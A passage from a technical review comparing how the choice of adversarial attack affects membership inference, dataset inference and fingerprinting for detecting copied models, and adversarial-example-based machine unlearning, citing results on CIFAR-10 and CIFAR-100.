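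*XposedMIA* (2026), which uses distances obtained from explanation methods, reports that non-members sometimes lie further from the boundary than members, the reverse of the usual assumption. Its test therefore uses a small set of records with known membership to choose both the threshold and which side of it counts as "member".

Scale errors matter when the threshold comes from a model unlike the target. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a test that sends the target only one query per image. The test first trains several surrogate models on similar data. Some provide gradients for a transfer attack. Others, called validation models, determine the size of the perturbation, which grows until their score for the correct class falls below a chosen level. If the target still labels the altered image correctly, OSLO classifies the original image as a member.

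The surrogates were not trained on the image, so they show roughly how much perturbation a non-member needs to be misclassified. But an adversarially trained target needs larger perturbations for almost every image, member or not. When Peng and colleagues attacked such a target using ordinary surrogates, OSLO flagged 95.6% of members and 52.7% of non-members. With adversarially trained surrogates, it flagged 15.7% of members and 0.7% of non-members, so a flagged image was much more likely to be a member.

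### Few false accusations

A membership test can have high average accuracy and still produce many false positives. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their tests identify nearly all members, so an accuracy of 88% implies that they also flag about 24% of non-members. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, the test would flag about 24,800 candidates, and about 4% of those would be members.

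*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes the usual equal split between members and non-members as unrealistic, because members are often a small part of the population. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue, however, that an equal split can occur, for instance when an attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies but not which one.

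Many researchers now report the share of members a test finds when it flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. By this measure, ordinary distance tests nearly fail. When it flagged 1% of non-members, Xu's CIFAR-10 test found 0.8% of members with untargeted HopSkipJump and 1.2% with the multi-targeted version. The sample seems to have included about 500 members, so the multi-targeted version found about two more images.

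More accurate distances helped more once Xu adjusted for how hard each image is to classify. The adjusted test shifts the image by one pixel in several directions, measures the distance for each shifted copy and subtracts the average of those distances from the original's distance. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 1.8% of CIFAR-10 members with untargeted HopSkipJump and 4.0% with the multi-targeted version. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.2% and 2.4%. The subtraction removes much of the natural variation between images but not the attack's errors, so those errors make up more of the remaining variation.

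OSLO makes a similar adjustment by choosing a separate perturbation size for each image. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it found 18.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with at most 2.7% for earlier label-only tests. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it found 6.7% of members, compared with 0.3%. OSLO needs only one query to the target model, but the tester had to train 18 surrogate models for this dataset.

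Peng and colleagues tried six transfer attacks within OSLO and found no significant difference between them on CIFAR-10. All six use gradients and the same validation models, differing mainly in how they make perturbations carry over to other models. Changing the stopping point had a much larger effect, as the table shows for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The last column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members.

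| When the perturbation stops growing | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged images that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label changes | 61.0% | 30.8% | 66% |
| Score for the correct class is below 0.1 | 13.1% | 3.0% | 81% |
| Score for the correct class is below 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% | 90% |

An adversarial example just past the surrogate models' boundary may not cross the target model's, even if the image was never in the training data. OSLO would then wrongly classify the image as a member. Moving the example further past the surrogates' boundary removes many of these false positives. A minimum-norm attack stops close to the boundary, so it would be a poor choice for OSLO, although it suits a test that measures distance to the boundary.

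The choice among label-only attacks may also matter more when false positives are costly. Peng and colleagues compared the highest precision, meaning the share of flagged images that were members, that each test reached while finding more than 1% of CIFAR-10 members. It was 61.3% for Gaussian noise with about 700 queries and 64.5% for HopSkipJump with about 6,000. QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that estimates the boundary's normal more efficiently, reached 71.4% with the same number of queries. These peaks could rest on a small number of images, since the sample had only 1,000 members, so the ranking is uncertain. (Dataset inference, a related test for copied models, avoids relying on individual images by combining the evidence from many.)

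Recent tests focus more on comparing each record with suitable reference models than on finding its shortest distance. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) includes a label-only test that moves a record towards a fixed point until its label changes. The test then compares the distance moved with the distances for the same record on several reference models. This path is usually longer than the shortest one, but that matters less because the test measures along the same path on every model.

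*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes testing only examples near a safety classifier's decision boundary. Its reasoning is that a reference model will also be confident about easy examples, so the target model's confidence reveals little about whether they were in its training data. Near the boundary, the reference model tends to be less confident, and any extra confidence from the target model is more likely to come from memorisation. The proposed tests use class scores. If the same reasoning applies to distance tests, accurate measurement would matter most for the shortest distances, where an error of a given size is most likely to change how the examples rank.

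## Does the attack change the verdict on whether a model was copied?

A thief can copy a model by taking its weights, by training a new model on the owner's data, or by querying the model and training on its answers. The owner must then show that the thief's model is a copy, and may have access to it only through the thief's online service.

Two kinds of test use adversarial attacks to judge whether a model was copied. Dataset inference measures how far the owner's training data lies from the suspect model's decision boundary. Fingerprinting checks whether the suspect model gives certain adversarial examples the same wrong labels as the owner's model. In dataset inference, searching in random directions usually gave stronger evidence than a gradient search, but with only ten private images the gradient search identified two copies that the random search missed. In fingerprinting, the result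 depends heavily on how far past the decision boundary the examples lie.

### Combining weak evidence from many records

Membership inference on a single record is often little better than guessing. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, pool the evidence from many records instead. The owner can do this because, unlike an outside attacker, they know which records they trained on. The test has three steps:

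1. On their own model, the owner measures distances to the decision boundary for private training images and for public images the model hasn't seen.
2. The owner trains a small network, called the regressor, to tell private images from public ones using only these distances.
3. The owner measures the same distances on the suspect model for a few private and public images, and puts them through the regressor. A t-test then compares the average scores of the two groups.

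The effect size is the gap between the averages, and the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large by chance. If the p-value is low enough, the owner concludes that the suspect model contains knowledge from the private data. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

Maini and colleagues show why pooling helps with a two-class linear model. Each record contains D noise values, and the model memorises a little of the noise from each of its m training records. This moves the training records slightly further from the boundary on average. The best guess about whether a single record was used in training is right with probability Φ(√(D/2m)). A comparison of averages over all m records is right with probability Φ(√(D/8)). With 900 noise values and 50,000 records, the first probability is 54% and the second is almost 100%.

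### MinGD and Blind Walk

The researchers measured distance in two ways. One of them, MinGD, needs the suspect model's gradients. It moves an image towards a chosen class in small steps of fixed size, and stops when the model predicts that class or after 500 steps. It repeats the search for each of ten classes under each of three norms: L2, L-infinity and L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. This gives 30 distances per image.

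Blind Walk needs only the model's predicted labels. It takes up to 50 equal steps in a random direction, stopping when the label changes. Repeating this for ten directions from each of three noise distributions again gives 30 distances. These distances sample the average-case margin, whereas MinGD approximates the shortest distance to each class.

The table shows effect sizes with ten private images, followed by approximate p-values in brackets.

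| How the thief made the model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the owner's model | 0.832 (10⁻⁵) | 1.839 (10⁻²⁷) | 1.047 (10⁻⁷) | 1.423 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Trained another architecture on the owner's data | 0.645 (10⁻⁴) | 1.400 (10⁻¹⁰) | 1.016 (10⁻⁶) | 1.471 (10⁻¹⁴) |
| Imitated the owner's model on the owner's data | 0.586 (10⁻⁴) | 0.778 (10⁻⁵) | 0.362 (10⁻²) | 1.098 (10⁻⁵) |
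| Imitated the owner's model on synthetic images | 0.371 (10⁻²) | 0.406 (10⁻²) | 0.466 (10⁻²) | 0.405 (10⁻²) |
| Queried the owner's model for labels | 0.475 (10⁻³) | 1.006 (10⁻⁴) | 0.270 (10⁻²) | 0.107 (10⁻¹) |
| Queried the owner's model for class scores | 0.563 (10⁻³) | 1.048 (10⁻⁴) | 0.385 (10⁻²) | 0.184 (10⁻¹) |
| No theft (independent model) | 0.103 (1) | −0.397 (0.675) | −0.242 (0.545) | −1.793 (1) |

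Each method has its own regressor, so the effect sizes may not be on the same scale and the p-values are safer to compare. On CIFAR-10, Blind Walk had a lower p-value for five of the six copies. But at a threshold of 0.05, both methods identified all six, so the choice of attack didn't change any verdict.

On CIFAR-100, the choice of attack changed the verdict for two copied models, one made by querying the original for labels and the other by querying it for class scores. MinGD identified both as copies, while Blind Walk was inconclusive. Revealing more private images can remove this difference. To identify the copy made from class scores, the owner had to reveal about 20 images with MinGD and 40 with Blind Walk.

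Maini and colleagues report that Blind Walk needs fewer than 30,000 queries to test 100 images, or 300 per image. HopSkipJump would need 250,000 queries for the same number of images, at the 2,500 per image that Choquette-Choo and colleagues used for membership inference. MinGD can take up to 15,000 gradient steps per image, although it stops early when it reaches the target class.

The test can also work when the private data makes up only part of the thief's training set. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Maini and colleagues trained a suspect model on other images plus 30% of the owner's. Ten private images were enough for a p-value of 0.008. When the model was trained on none of the owner's images, the p-value was 0.31.

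### Why did random directions work better?

Maini and colleagues suggest two reasons for Blind Walk's lead. One is that it measures the average-case margin rather than the shortest distance to another class. Most images, including training images, have an adversarial example nearby, so the shortest distance may reflect a small region of another class rather than how firmly the model has learned the image. A random direction will usually miss such regions.

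This explanation requires a curved boundary, which deep networks have, because in a two-class linear model the shortest distance and the median random distance rank images identically. In membership tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, however, HopSkipJump's estimates of the shortest distance identified training images better than random noise did, given enough queries. Those tests used a small, overfitted network and a single threshold, so the result may not hold for larger networks and a regressor that uses 30 distances.

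The other suggested reason is that gradient methods may be numerically unstable, for instance if gradients vanish on the training images the model is most confident about. But gradient attacks did about as well as HopSkipJump in the membership tests, so gradients don't generally make an attack worse.

MinGD itself may be the problem. It stops at the first point with the target label and, unlike FAB, never moves back towards the original image to shorten the perturbation. Its L2 step of 0.01 is also fairly coarse, about 8% of the median distance of 0.13 that HopSkipJump found on a CIFAR-10 network.

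Neither reason explains the CIFAR-100 results, where MinGD had the larger effect size only for the three copies whose makers started without the private images or the owner's weights. Perhaps such copies inherit the position of the nearest boundary more reliably than they inherit the average margin. But this pattern didn't appear on CIFAR-10, and two of the three differences were small.

Maini and colleagues present both reasons as conjectures, and their experiments don't separate them. Putting HopSkipJump's distances through the same regressor would help separate them, because HopSkipJump searches for the shortest distance without using gradients. A result no better than MinGD's would support the average-case explanation, while one that matched Blind Walk's would make it more likely that the problem lies in MinGD's gradient search. MinGD aims at particular classes and Blind Walk accepts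 any change of label, so a fair test would also have to give both the same targets.

### Accusing an innocent developer

A false accusation could lead to a lawsuit, so the test needs a low rate of false positives. The independent models in the table are weaker evidence of this than they seem. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the independent model had trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. Those images were therefore further from its boundary than usual, which made the owner's private images look close. This probably explains the strongly negative effect size of −1.793 on CIFAR-100.

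Szyller and colleagues built a fairer control by splitting the CIFAR-10 training images randomly in half. The owner trained on one half and an independent developer on the other, and the public images came from the test set. The table shows Blind Walk's results with ten private images.

| Model | CIFAR-10 effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100 effect size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 1.62 (10⁻¹⁸) | 1.80 (10⁻³⁰) |
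| Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.32 (10⁻²) |
| Independent, trained on the public images | −0.29 (0.46) | −0.37 (0.67) |

The test wrongly identified the developer's model as a copy on both datasets. Revealing more private images increased the confidence of this false result. Neither using a larger regressor nor training it on some of the developer's images solved the problem.

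Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on the same kind of data are hard to tell apart because they have similar margins, but that can't be the whole explanation. The developer's model had seen neither the owner's images nor the test images. If both sets were random draws from one distribution, the model's margins on them should have been equal on average. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ suggests that the two sets differed in some other way, or that the test handled them differently. Owners could look for such a difference by testing several models they know to be independent, provided none had trained on the public images.

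The linear theory also looks less reassuring when the owner reveals only k of the m training records. By Szyller and colleagues' formula, the probability of a false accusation is then

1 − Φ(√(kD/8m))

With 900 noise values and 50,000 training records, an owner who reveals ten records has a 44% chance of accusing an innocent developer. That figure comes from a formula that sets the threshold halfway between the expected results for a copy and an independent model, while the t-test lets the owner choose a stricter threshold. Revealing more records lowers the risk but exposes more of the owner's private data.

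These experiments used only Blind Walk, so it is unclear whether MinGD would lead to an accusation against the same developer. If the private and public images differ in some way, both methods could detect it. The owner would probably use Blind Walk first, since MinGD needs access to the suspect model's gradients, which may require a court order. A false accusation from Blind Walk could start an expensive legal case.

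The same researchers raise the possibility that a dishonest owner could create false positives on purpose, but leave it as an open question.

### Hiding a copy with adversarial training

A thief can also avoid detection by training on adversarial examples. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on all of the owner's data, but replaced the images with PGD examples that had an L-infinity budget of 10/255. The Blind Walk test was inconclusive for the copies on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the effect size was 1.59 for the owner's model but 0.12 for the copy (p = 0.15). On CIFAR-100, it was 1.58 for the owner's model but 0.11 for the copy (p = 0.43).

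This lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Longer random walks didn't help the owner. On CIFAR-10, the p-value was still 0.16 with a limit of 200 steps.

MinGD might do better here. Adversarial training pushes the nearest boundary away from the training images, and the effect may be weaker for images the model hasn't seen. That difference would appear in the shortest distance even if it didn't appear in the average margin. Szyller and colleagues did not test MinGD, so this is a guess.

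### Fingerprints made from adversarial examples

In fingerprinting, the owner concludes that the suspect model is a copy if it gives enough of the adversarial examples the same wrong labels as the owner's model. An independent model has a different decision boundary, so it usually gives many of these examples their original labels.

The owner has full access to their own model, so they can use gradients to create the fingerprints even if the suspect model returns only labels. The more important choice is where the attack stops. A good fingerprint has to survive changes a thief might make, such as fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the weights). It also has to be unique, meaning that independent models shouldn't give it the same wrong label.

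Examples far past the boundary are more likely to survive fine-tuning. Take the earlier classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and suppose that fine-tuning raises f by 0.5 everywhere. DeepFool's example had f = −0.1, so its label returns to "positive" and it no longer works as a fingerprint. PGD's example had f = −2, so it stays "negative". But examples close to the boundary are more likely to be unique to the model, because a larger perturbation is more likely to change the label on other models too.

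Cao and colleagues' IPGuard uses points near the decision boundary of the owner's model. UAP uses universal perturbations, each of which changes the labels a model assigns to many images. Two methods from 2026 are meant to improve on both.

### Calculating how far to go

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, calculate a suitable distance for each image with a method called AnaFP. They first use Carlini-Wagner to find a short perturbation δ that reaches the boundary of the owner's model. They then multiply it by a stretch factor τ, which must satisfy

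1 + 2e / (c‖δ‖) < τ < M / (2L‖δ‖)

The lower limit is meant to ensure that the fingerprint survives a thief's changes to the model. In it, e is the most that those changes could move any logit at the fingerprint, and c is the length of the gradient of the logit gap at the boundary. The upper limit is meant to keep the fingerprint unique. M is the smallest lead that the correct logit has in any independent model at the original image, and L limits how fast those models' logits can change with distance.

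At (2, 1) in the example, f is 5, the shortest perturbation has length 1 and the gradient has length 5. Suppose that fine-tuning can move each logit by 0.5. If both logits move against the fingerprint, f rises by 1, so f has to be below −1 beforehand for the fingerprint to survive. This requires a stretch factor above 1.2.

Suppose also that the correct logit leads by at least 6 in every independent model, and that no logit changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most 4 per unit, so these models keep the original label up to a distance of 1.5. Any stretch factor between 1.2 and 1.5 satisfies both limits. AnaFP uses the value farthest from both limits, which here is 1.35.

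The attack affects the range of stretch factors that work, because the upper limit falls when the attack returns a longer perturbation than necessary. For example, the perturbation from (2, 1) towards the origin reaches the boundary after 1.118. It still needs a stretch factor of at least 1.2, but the upper limit is 1.34 instead of 1.5, so the range is less than half as wide. If the perturbation is twice the shortest length, no stretch factor works. Blind Walk's perturbations are usually much longer than that, so they would be useless for this method, even though they work well for dataset inference.

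Yang and colleagues suggest DeepFool or PGD as faster replacements for Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool fits the formula directly, but PGD's examples would first need to be trimmed back to the boundary. With ε = 1, PGD's untrimmed example in the toy case happens to satisfy both conditions, since f is −2 and the L2 length is 1.414. With ε = 1.1, the length is 1.556, which is too long to guarantee uniqueness.

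### How much does the stopping point matter?

No owner can examine every possible copy and independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimated the limits from six of each. The most cautious estimates left no valid fingerprints. Median estimates left 56, which separated copies from independent models with an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10. The loosest estimates left 1,158, but the AUC fell to 0.896.

The researchers also kept the attack fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the stretch factor. AnaFP did better than versions that enforced only the survival limit or only the uniqueness limit, and better than a version that gave every fingerprint the same gap between the top two class scores. The perturbation's direction stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the stopping point matters.

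The next table breaks down the CIFAR-10 results by what the thief did to the model. In distillation, the thief trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs.

| Thief's change | IPGuard | UAP | AnaFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.741 | 0.868 | 0.979 |
| Adversarial training | 0.616 | 0.783 | 0.983 |
| Distillation | 0.559 | 0.679 | 0.756 |

The methods identified pruned copies about equally well, but their results differed clearly on fine-tuned and adversarially trained copies. All three methods did worst on distilled copies, probably because a distilled copy learns a new boundary from scratch. At the threshold Yang and colleagues report for distilled copies, AnaFP caught 80% of them but also flagged 22% of independent models as copies.

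Besides using the Carlini-Wagner attack, AnaFP starts from images that the owner's model classifies with high confidence and uses the reference models to reject unsuitable fingerprints, so its better results don't prove that Carlini-Wagner is the best attack for fingerprints. IPGuard takes about one minute on a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP and almost five hours for UAP.

### Moving towards several boundaries at once

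*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places fingerprints near the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet. With ten classes, the attack might aim for a score of 0.40 for the target class and 0.067 for each of the others. The thief's modifications would then have to shift the gap between two logits by 1.79 to change the label. At a point near a single boundary, with scores of 0.52 and 0.48, a shift of 0.08 would be enough. An IrisFP fingerprint can therefore tolerate larger changes to the model without being deep inside the target class.

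The method makes several variants of each example, with randomly chosen target classes, and treats the group as one fingerprint. It then keeps the groups that best separate known copies from known independent models, and gives each group its own matching threshold.

The table shows overall AUCs from both papers.

| Test | IPGuard | UAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.715 | 0.850 | 0.957 (AnaFP) |
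| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.893 (AnaFP) |
| Geng and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.675 | 0.732 | 0.893 (IrisFP) |
| Geng and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.654 | 0.761 | 0.916 (IrisFP) |

These figures don't show whether AnaFP or IrisFP is better, because the two papers tested different sets of models. The older methods scored lower in Geng and colleagues' tests, which suggests those tests were harder.

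Most of IrisFP's advantage seems to come from the steps after the attack. On CIFAR-10, the examples near the meeting point alone had an AUC of only 0.691, slightly above IPGuard and below UAP. Selecting the best examples raised this to 0.748, grouping them raised it to 0.812, and adding separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. An owner who already has a reasonable attack may gain more from better selection and thresholds than from a new attack.

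The thief's training method also affects how the fingerprinting methods compare. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies, IrisFP had an AUC of 0.929, while UAP had 0.346. ADV-TRA, which uses chains of adversarial examples that cross several boundaries, had 0.025. An AUC that low means independent models almost always matched the fingerprints better than the copies did. Adversarial training may have corrected the mistakes the owner was looking for.

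Yet in Yang and colleagues' tests, ADV-TRA scored 0.742 on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies, so the details of that training, or of the test, must matter a lot. IrisFP didn't always succeed either, scoring 0.704 on adversarially trained MNIST copies, compared with 0.946 for UAP.

### When the perturbation itself is the evidence

*DeepTaster* (Park, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) uses the pattern of the perturbation instead of the new label. It runs FGSM on the suspect model, subtracts the original images from the adversarial ones, and converts the resulting perturbations to the frequency domain. A classifier then compares them with perturbations from models of several architectures that the owner trained on the private dataset. If more than half of the perturbations are similar enough, the owner concludes that the suspect model was trained on the same data.

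With CIFAR-10, MNIST or Tiny-ImageNet as the private dataset, this method identified every suspect model trained on the full dataset with one of three known architectures. Without the conversion to frequencies, it missed almost all of them. It also failed completely on CIFAR-10 models with two architectures that the classifier hadn't seen. When adversarial examples made up 5% or more of a thief's training data, the detection rate fell to 60%.

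The innocent models in DeepTaster's main test had all trained on different datasets from the private one, such as MNIST when the private dataset was CIFAR-10. This is easier than the problem Szyller and colleagues posed for dataset inference, where both developers had images of the same kind. DeepTaster produced no false positives in this test, but that is little evidence that it would avoid them when two companies collect similar data.

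Park and colleagues also found that DeepTaster was about 7.7% more accurate with FGSM than with PGD on CIFAR-10, even though PGD is usually the stronger attack. They don't establish why. One possibility is that FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, while PGD's later steps depend on the boundary's shape further from that image, which may vary more between models trained on the same data.

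Both attacks use gradients and a fixed budget, so the comparison doesn't show how a label-only attack would perform. Such an attack could add patterns of its own. The owner could not use RayS with DeepTaster, for example, without at least training the classifier on RayS perturbations made with the same query budget, since the budget affects their frequencies.

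## Does the attack change how well a model forgets data?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Several unlearning methods use adversarial attacks, and the choice of attack affects some of them more than others. Replacing PGD with a weaker attack in the AMUN method usually made the model forget less. Another method, ZS-PAG, reached almost the same accuracy with four different attacks.

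### What a model should do after forgetting

People can ask a company to delete their data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A developer may also want to remove data that is out of date or that someone has tampered with. A model that has already learned from the data doesn't change when the files are deleted. Retraining it from scratch without the data would remove their influence, but this takes a lot of computation. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model and compare the result with a retrained one.

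The retrained model's behavior depends on which data the developer removed. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The new model still labelled 94.5% of the removed images correctly, about the same as for test images, because it had learned each class from other examples. It was, however, less confident about the removed images than about those it had trained on. If the developer removes a whole class, the retrained model never predicts that class, so its accuracy on those images is zero.

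Some researchers instead want the model to get the forgotten images wrong. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) and *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025), by Nahass, Wang and colleagues, both take this approach. A hospital might, for example, want images from an outdated scanner to stop influencing a model's predictions. Nahass and colleagues accept that a retrained model is the right standard for privacy. By that standard, a model that mislabelled every image in the random 10% would have failed badly.

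### Using only the new label

One simple way to make a model forget a class is to fine-tune it on images from that class with random wrong labels. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue that this also distorts the boundaries between the other classes. They noticed that a model retrained without that class assigns most of the forgotten images to particular classes, and they use an attack to guess which classes those are.

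The unlearning method Boundary Shrink takes one FGSM step from each image and records the model's label at the new point. It then discards the adversarial example and fine-tunes the model on the original image with that label. Two attacks that lead to the same label would therefore give the same result, even if their perturbations differed. In Nicholson and Emanuele's tests, PGD and the Square Attack tended to produce the same wrong labels, so Boundary Shrink may not be very sensitive to the choice of attack.

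The size of the step could still matter. Chen, Gao and colleagues want to find the nearest wrong class, but they use a large ε because the perturbation doesn't have to be invisible. A large step can skip the nearest class. Suppose the label changes to B at a distance of 1 along the step's direction and to C at a distance of 2. A step of length 3 ends in C, although B is closer.

Nahass and colleagues also report that a single FGSM step often gets stuck at a poor solution. They take many signed steps of decreasing size, add random noise to the gradient, and optionally include a penalty meant to keep the perturbation short. They prove that the search approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but that point isn't necessarily the nearest one on the decision boundary.

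In *Layer Attack Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and Woo (2023) reduce the computation the attack needs by perturbing the features that enter the network's last layer instead of the image. Their attack, Partial-PGD, computes gradients through that layer alone, and the unlearning step changes only that layer's weights. If the last layer is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in this feature space, so a formula like DeepFool's could in principle find the nearest boundary exactly. That would limit how much attacks could differ. However, a small change to the features may not correspond to any small change to a real image.

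### Training on the adversarial examples themselves

AMUN uses the adversarial example as well as its label. For each image to be forgotten, it finds an adversarial example with the budget-doubling search described earlier, using PGD under the L2 norm. It then fine-tunes the model on these examples with their wrong labels and on the original images with their correct labels. It also includes the retained images if they are available.

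The wrong labels do little damage because they match what the model already predicts at those points. Fine-tuning makes the model more confident in the wrong label near the original image, which tends to lower its confidence on the original. Retraining has a similar effect on confidence.

The earlier classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, shows why the adversarial example should be close. At (2, 1), f is 5, and it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Suppose that fine-tuning aims for f = 5 at the original and f = −5 at the adversarial example. If the adversarial example is 2 units away, straight across the boundary, f is already −5 there and nothing has to change. If it is 1.02 units away, like DeepFool's example, f has to change almost twice as fast. If the model can't become that steep, it has to become less confident at the original.

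Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested whether the perturbation's direction also matters. They replaced each adversarial example with a random point at the same distance and kept the wrong label. Test accuracy fell much further, especially without the retained images. A random step of this length rarely reaches the decision boundary, so the model still gives most of these points their original label. The wrong label therefore contradicts what the model has learned.

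Giving the original images the adversarial labels, as Boundary Shrink does, also reduced accuracy. But Boundary Shrink was designed for forgetting whole classes, and a model retrained without a class gets every image in that class wrong. When the images to forget are chosen at random, their wrong labels conflict with the correct labels of similar images that the model should still recognise.

### What happened with a weaker attack

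Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced PGD with a variant of FGSM to see how much the attack matters. The variant computes the gradient once and keeps moving along the gradient's signs until the label changes. If this fails after a few steps, it adds a small random perturbation and starts again. It is much faster than PGD, but its perturbations were larger than PGD's for more than 96% of the images.

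The researchers measured unlearning by how closely the model matched a retrained one in accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images, and in the AUC of a membership test meant to distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones. The table shows the average of the four differences in percentage points (lower is better), with AUC also on a scale of 0 to 100. The transfer column uses PGD examples made on separately trained copies of the same architecture.

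| Images forgotten | Retained images available | PGD | FGSM variant | PGD, transferred | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.33 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 10% | No | 1.94 | 3.46 | 3.07 | 4.11 |
| 50% | No | 2.51 | 3.29 | 6.70 | 4.29 |

The FGSM variant did worse than PGD in every setting, though in the first setting the difference (0.30) was only slightly larger than the variation between FGSM runs (0.25). AMUN with the weaker attack still beat earlier methods in three of the four settings, but not in all of them, as the paper implies. The exception was when the model had to forget half of the data and the retained images were available. Transferred examples beat the earlier methods in only two settings.

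The method section, the appendix text and the row label in the results table all give the number of PGD steps as 50, but the table's caption gives 10. The caption is probably wrong, because the PGD results are identical to the paper's main results, which used 50 steps.

The weaker attack, FGSM, did harm mainly by making the model forget less completely. Without the retained images, switching from PGD to FGSM raised the membership test's AUC from 0.522 to 0.566 when the model had to forget 10% of the data, and from 0.526 to 0.545 when it had to forget half. Test accuracy was slightly higher with FGSM in three of the four settings, so someone who looked only at test accuracy might have concluded that FGSM was better.

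Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues think the longer perturbations are the main reason. When the adversarial example is far from the original image, the model can fit both without changing much. This would also explain why the FGSM version worked better when they left the original images out of fine-tuning.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two attacks' perturbations also differed in direction. PGD used the L2 norm, while FGSM's signed direction suits the L-infinity norm. A cleaner test would lengthen PGD's perturbations to match FGSM's without changing their directions.

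### What the theory says about distance

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove a bound for forgetting one image with one step of gradient descent. Let θ₀ be the original model's parameters, θ′ the parameters after the step, and θᵤ those of the retrained model. Then

‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θ₀ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)(L‖δ‖ − C)

Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and β limits how fast its gradient can change with the parameters. C combines several losses and is larger when the adversarial example gives the original model a high loss for the correct label, and when the retrained model makes the same mistake on that example.

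A shorter perturbation lowers the bound if C stays the same, but C also depends on the attack. The proof assumes that the original model's loss on the image is almost zero, so its loss at the adversarial example can't exceed about L‖δ‖. An attack does best when it raises the loss to that limit. This suggests that a perturbation does more harm if it is long because its direction is poor than if it goes further in a good direction. The proof is only a rough guide because it also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, which isn't true of deep networks.

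It does help explain why longer perturbations aren't always a problem. In one experiment, the researchers lowered L by limiting how quickly each layer's output could change, and the adversarial examples were then further from the originals for more than 97% of images. Yet after AMUN removed 10% of the data without access to the retained images, the membership test's AUC was 0.496, compared with 0.500 for a retrained model. It is therefore fair to compare perturbation lengths between attacks on the same model, but not between different models.

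Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's follow-up dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (December 2025), repeats the comparison of PGD and FGSM, including the conflicting step counts, and tests no other attacks. It adds evidence that smoother models make adversarial examples transfer better, which should also improve the bound.

To forget whole classes, the dissertation uses a different method that needs no adversarial attack. A model retrained without the automobile class, for example, tends to label automobiles as trucks. Many unlearning methods remove the class but don't reproduce this pattern, so a membership test can tell their models from retrained ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny estimates the pattern from how similar the classes' weights are in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the method's gap to a retrained model on that membership test was 46% smaller than that of the best earlier method.

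### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for missing data

Sometimes a developer still has the images a model should forget but no longer has the rest of the training data. Fine-tuning on those images alone can make the model less accurate on other classes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, use adversarial examples in place of the missing images. Perturbations contain patterns that the model associates with the new label, so an altered cat image that the model labels as a dog may activate some of the same features as a real dog image.

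Their method, ZS-PAG, works in three steps:

1. Use PGD to push each forgotten image towards the class with the second-highest score.
2. Feed about 100 of these examples per retained class through the original model and record the inputs to each layer. Find the main directions in which these inputs vary, which together form a protected subspace.
3. Fine-tune the model on the forgotten images with new labels, but remove the part of each weight update that lies in the protected subspace.

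The update to a layer's weights w is

w ← w − ηP∇ℓ, with P = I − SSᵀ

where η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the unlearning loss, and the columns of S are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the protected subspace. If a layer's input r lies in this subspace, then Pr = 0 and the update leaves w·r unchanged.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and retained images activate only the first while forgotten images activate both. The method would change only the second weight, so the layer's output would change for forgotten images but not for retained ones.

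ZS-PAG also chooses new labels for the forgotten images by estimating which labels would most reduce the loss on the stand-ins, with a penalty for labels close to the original. This raised accuracy on the retained classes by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared four attacks by making a vision transformer, a type of image network, forget one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

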